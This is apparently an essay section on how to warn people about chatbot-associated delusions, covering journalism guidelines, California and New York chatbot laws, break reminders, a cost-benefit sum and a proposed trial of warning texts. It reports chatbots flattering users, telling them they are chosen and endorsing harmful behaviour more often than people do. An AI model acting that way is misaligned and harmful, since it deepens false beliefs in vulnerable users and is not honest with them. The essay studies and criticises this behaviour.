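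However, most of the Vanderbilt patients with psychosis that raters linked to chatbots were in their first episode, and many people in a first episode have no psychiatrist to give them a leaflet. A company could find some of them by looking for all-night conversations, but users might reasonably object to having their conversations searched for signs of psychosis. A message like "we have noticed something about you" is also personal feedback, which may affect people more than general information does.

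A sensible compromise is probably to give everyone a calm, general message and give patients and families a more detailed one. A company that contacts an individual user should describe what it has observed, such as nine hours of conversation since midnight, without suggesting a diagnosis.

### What journalists can borrow from suicide reporting

Reporters already have guidelines for covering suicide, a harm that coverage can spread. In guidance updated in 2023, the World Health Organization asks them to avoid prominent or repeated stories, sensational language, details of the method and simple explanations of why someone died. It also asks them to say where readers can get help and to report on people who coped with suicidal thoughts. The Illinois Department of Public Health's *Media Guidelines for Reporting on Suicide* has much the same purpose and cites more than 100 studies on the risk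 of contagion. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP, 2025) recommends neutral headlines and stories that include recovery as well as crisis.

Nothing comparable exists for AI-associated delusions. In September 2025, AHCJ held an hour-long webinar for reporters, *AI chatbots and mental health* (2025). The speakers included Torous and Rebecca Ruiz, who had covered the subject for Mashable. In an interview with AHCJ, Ruiz said she hoped journalists would avoid "stigmatizing or sensationalizing" such problems. AHCJ directed its members to the foundation's suicide guidelines.

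Those guidelines apply directly to the many stories about AI psychosis that involve a suicide. Most of the articles that Chung and colleagues collected listed no helpline, which a newspaper could add in one line.

The rule about leaving out details may need adjusting for the delusions themselves. James recognised himself in the article about Allan Brooks because of its detail. Details of how the belief grew, how long it took and what happened to the person's sleep seem worth printing. It is less clear that reporters should print long extracts in which a chatbot tells someone that they are chosen. A reader whose own chatbot says similar things might take the extracts as confirmation, so a reporter who prints them should state next to them that the chatbot's claims were false.

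### Rewriting a headline

Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a 2025 story from Futurism with the headline "People Are Becoming Obsessed With ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions". Here is what it might look like as a warning:

> **If you are hardly sleeping and sure your chatbot has told you something huge, show someone the conversation.** Chatbots tend to agree with people, even when people are wrong. A small number of users have come to believe false and sometimes dangerous things during long conversations. One rough estimate is one person in 10,000 a year, but nobody knows the true figure. People have recovered from this. Using a chatbot a lot does not mean you are ill, and neither does worrying about this. But call a doctor or a crisis line today if you have hardly slept for several nights and still feel full of energy, if you are keeping a plan with a chatbot secret, or if you have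 stopped your medication because of what it told you. If you see these signs in someone close to you, make the call yourself.

The table explains the changes.

| In the headline | In the warning | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "People" | One in 10,000 a year, with a caveat | Readers otherwise guess the number, and probably guess too high |
| "Obsessed" | Sleep, secrecy and medication | "Obsessed" could describe millions of healthy users, and few people would admit to it |
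| "With ChatGPT" | Chatbots tend to agree with people | The risk is not limited to one company, and knowing about the flattery gives users a reason to discount it |
| "Spiraling" | People have recovered | "Spiraling" suggests that nobody can stop once it starts |
| "Severe Delusions" | False and sometimes dangerous beliefs | A person in the middle of an episode does not think they are deluded |
| No advice | Show someone, or call | Fear is more useful when there is something to do about it |

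The sentence about worrying is a very short form of nocebo education. It comes before the list of signs so that readers won't take it as permission to ignore them.

Fewer people would click on the new version, which is a serious disadvantage because many families first heard of the problem through alarming stories that summer. A newspaper could keep its original headline, if it is accurate, and print the warning in a box beside the story. The advice to show somebody the conversation could also go wrong if the person shows it to another believer or another chatbot.

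### What the law requires on the screen

Lawmakers have moved faster than researchers on warnings inside the product. By July 2026, twelve US states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York have gone furthest. Their main laws on notices are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and a New York law in force since November 2025, published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Both laws apply to "companion" chatbots, which California defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. That definition is probably broad enough to include some general assistants.

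| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | When a reasonable person could be misled; always for users the company knows are minors | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | Known minors, at least every three hours | Not required |
| Referral to a crisis service | Users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same |

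California and New York added stronger protections for children in 2026. In September, California's governor signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law imposes time limits on minors and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A June draft set the default limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*). New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots' conversations with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

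These laws fit suicide better than delusion. They require referral to a crisis service when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. A man who has gone four nights without sleep and believes he is about to save the world may mention neither, and he will seem happy with the chatbot. The laws also fit poorly by age. California doesn't require chatbots to remind adults to stop, yet few of the Human Line accounts were about someone under 18.

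### Do reminders work?

No published trial seems to have tested whether any of these notices prevents delusions. The nearest evidence on break reminders comes from online gambling. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a site that showed a pop-up message after 1,000 consecutive games on its slot machines. Few players stopped in response. A plain message ended 0.67% of the sessions, and a version that also told players how unusual such long sessions were and mentioned common false beliefs about gambling ended 1.39%.

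Someone who believes a conversation is about to change history has even less reason to take a break than a gambler. A reminder might work better earlier, when the user is only enjoying the conversation and could still go to bed. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest prompts that respond to intensive use, including "sleep nudges" at night. That seems more promising than a notice every three hours, which would also interrupt a programmer working in the middle of the day.

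The notice that a chatbot is not human has drawn stronger criticism. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that such reminders could increase distress in people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A lonely person who has found some comfort in talking to a chatbot might be upset to be told every three hours that it isn't human. WUWM (2026), Milwaukee's public radio station, reports that they also worry people may confide more once reminded they are talking to a machine, without the confidentiality they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

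Their paper is an opinion piece and does not show that the notices have hurt anyone. The two researchers still think carefully timed reminders could be useful, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of the best wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence. Until those studies are done, New York is in effect giving every user of a companion chatbot an untested message several times a day.

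A more basic problem with this notice is that people with AI-associated delusions often already know the chatbot isn't human. James wanted to free ChatGPT, but he did not think there was a person inside it. A user can accept the statement "You are not communicating with a human" and still believe the chatbot is a conscious machine, a spirit or a god, and might even take the notice as official confirmation. California's June draft addressed such beliefs more directly by requiring companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be sentient or conscious in conversations with children.

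A notice about flattery would address the suspected cause more directly. It might read, "This chatbot tends to agree with you. Check anything important with someone you trust." Researchers writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute doubt that a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to overcome people's deep tendency to treat chatbots as human, and a notice about flattery could fail for the same reason. The relapse of the woman who had worked with language models suggests that it might also do little for someone who has stopped sleeping.

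### When is a warning worth sending?

Even a good warning will alarm some people who are in no danger. Whether to send it depends on how many people it alarms, how badly, and how many others it helps. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

A message reaches a million users. It prevents 20 serious cases and causes 1,000 false alarms, meaning that 1,000 healthy people come to fear they are losing their minds. If H is the harm of one serious case and h is the harm of one false alarm, the message does more good than harm when

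20 × H > 1,000 × h, or H > 50 × h.

The warning is worth sending if preventing one serious case outweighs causing 50 false alarms. Most people would accept that trade if a false alarm meant one bad evening, since a serious case can mean weeks in hospital, the end of a marriage or a death. The answer is much less obvious if each false alarm means two weeks of insomnia and a trip to an emergency department, because 50 of them add up to 700 bad days. Making false alarms milder can therefore do as much good as making them rarer, which is the best argument for the calm tone and the line about worry.

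The figure of 20 prevented cases is more doubtful than the number of false alarms. At Alexander's looser estimate of one in 10,000, a million average users would have about 100 cases a year, so a warning would have to stop a fifth of them to prevent 20, which is a lot to expect from a paragraph of text. At the stricter estimate, there would be only 10 cases to prevent. If the warning prevented two of those and still caused 1,000 false alarms, preventing one case would have to outweigh the harm of 500 false alarms for the warning to be worthwhile.

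The calculation also has to allow for the possibility that the message makes some people seriously ill. If it prevents 20 cases and causes c others, the condition becomes

(20 − c) × H > 1,000 × h.

If c is 10, the message is worth sending only if one serious case outweighs 100 false alarms. If c is 20 or more, the message is not worth sending. Nobody has measured c, but nothing suggests that it is near that high, and it may well be zero.

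### Changing the chatbot instead

Making a chatbot less sycophantic protects users even if they never read, believe or remember a warning. It also protects people who have lost insight, whom warnings reach last, if at all. The change carries no nocebo risk because nobody needs to know about it. Safety engineers generally rank warnings below removing a hazard or guarding against it, for much the same reasons.

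Legislators have begun to try this. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the state's new law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output to children, including "excessive praise or flattery". But "excessive" is hard to define. The June draft defined it as validation that serves to keep users engaged and is likely to impair their autonomy or decisions, which a court might struggle to apply to a single cheerful reply. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, made a similar complaint about New York's law, telling LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear.

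Companies also have a reason to resist. The California committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users still trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to use them again. OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5 friendlier again suggests how strong this incentive can be.

Product changes can also do harm. Users who are attached to a particular model may grieve when a company alters or withdraws it, as the Florida man did. A chatbot that challenges every unusual idea would be tiresome for novelists and perhaps insulting to religious users. One company's change also cannot help people who use a rival's chatbot or run a freely available model on their own computers.

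Warnings are still useful because they can reach families, cover every company's products and go out this week. But they rely on people, who may be tired and up late at night, to resist a machine that its makers designed to be agreeable. The law should not let a company comply by adding a line of small print without making its product less flattering. Companies should first remove the dangers they can, then warn people about the rest.

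### A trial of warning texts

Companies, newspapers and governments are already choosing between different wordings, so somebody ought to find out which works best. A useful trial would recruit adults who use chatbots heavily and randomly assign them to one of four texts:

- the notice that the law already requires, and nothing else
- an alarming text that uses the name "AI psychosis"
- a text like the rewritten warning above, without its reassurance about heavy use and worry
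- the same text with a short explanation of the nocebo effect

Researchers should randomise whole households, so that relatives see the same text and can act on it. Participants in New York would already be receiving the "not human" notices that the law requires, and these could hide differences between the texts. Earlier warnings may have had the same effect in the WiFi experiments. Recruiting in places with and without such laws would help.

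Over six months, the researchers would track sleep, worry, hours of chatbot use, unusual experiences and whether people think they have AI psychosis. Clinicians who did not know which text each person had seen would interview everyone who reported a problem and a random sample of those who did not. These interviews would separate correct alarms from false ones. The trial should also record who sought help, how soon after the first symptoms, and who arranged it. The best text would bring ill people to a doctor sooner without worrying many others. A text that only made everyone less likely to think they were ill might look just as good on a questionnaire.

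The number of people required is the main difficulty. For a trial with the usual standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), the approximate number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people who have the outcome in the two groups being compared. The next table applies this to several outcomes. Apart from the one-in-10,000 estimate and OpenAI's 0.07%, the rates are assumptions.

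| Outcome | Rate without the better text | Rate with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| False self-labelling | 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| New delusions, people at very high risk | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania in messages, one week | 0.07% | 0.056% | 504,000 |
| New delusions, average users, one year | 0.01% | 0.008% | 3.5 million |

An ordinary university team could run the study in the first row, so it could find out which text causes the least needless worry, but not which prevents the most delusions. The study in the second row would be possible if it recruited people at very high risk, such as patients at clinics for people with early signs of psychosis. However, a text that works for someone with a psychiatrist may not work for someone without one.

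Only a company could attempt the last two rows. OpenAI, which already looks for signs of psychosis or mania in messages, could show different notices to different users and compare the results. But a notice about psychosis might change what people type as well as how they feel, since some users might hide their beliefs. The company would also be experimenting on users' mental health and judging the results itself, so outside researchers should register the plan in advance, withdraw any notice that is clearly making people worse, and hold the data.

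The law is starting to produce some data, though not the kind such a trial needs. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many crisis referrals for suicide and self-harm they issued in the previous year, and the state will publish data from the reports. A small change to the form would add the number of users who received a warning about delusions and how many of them took a break or asked for help.
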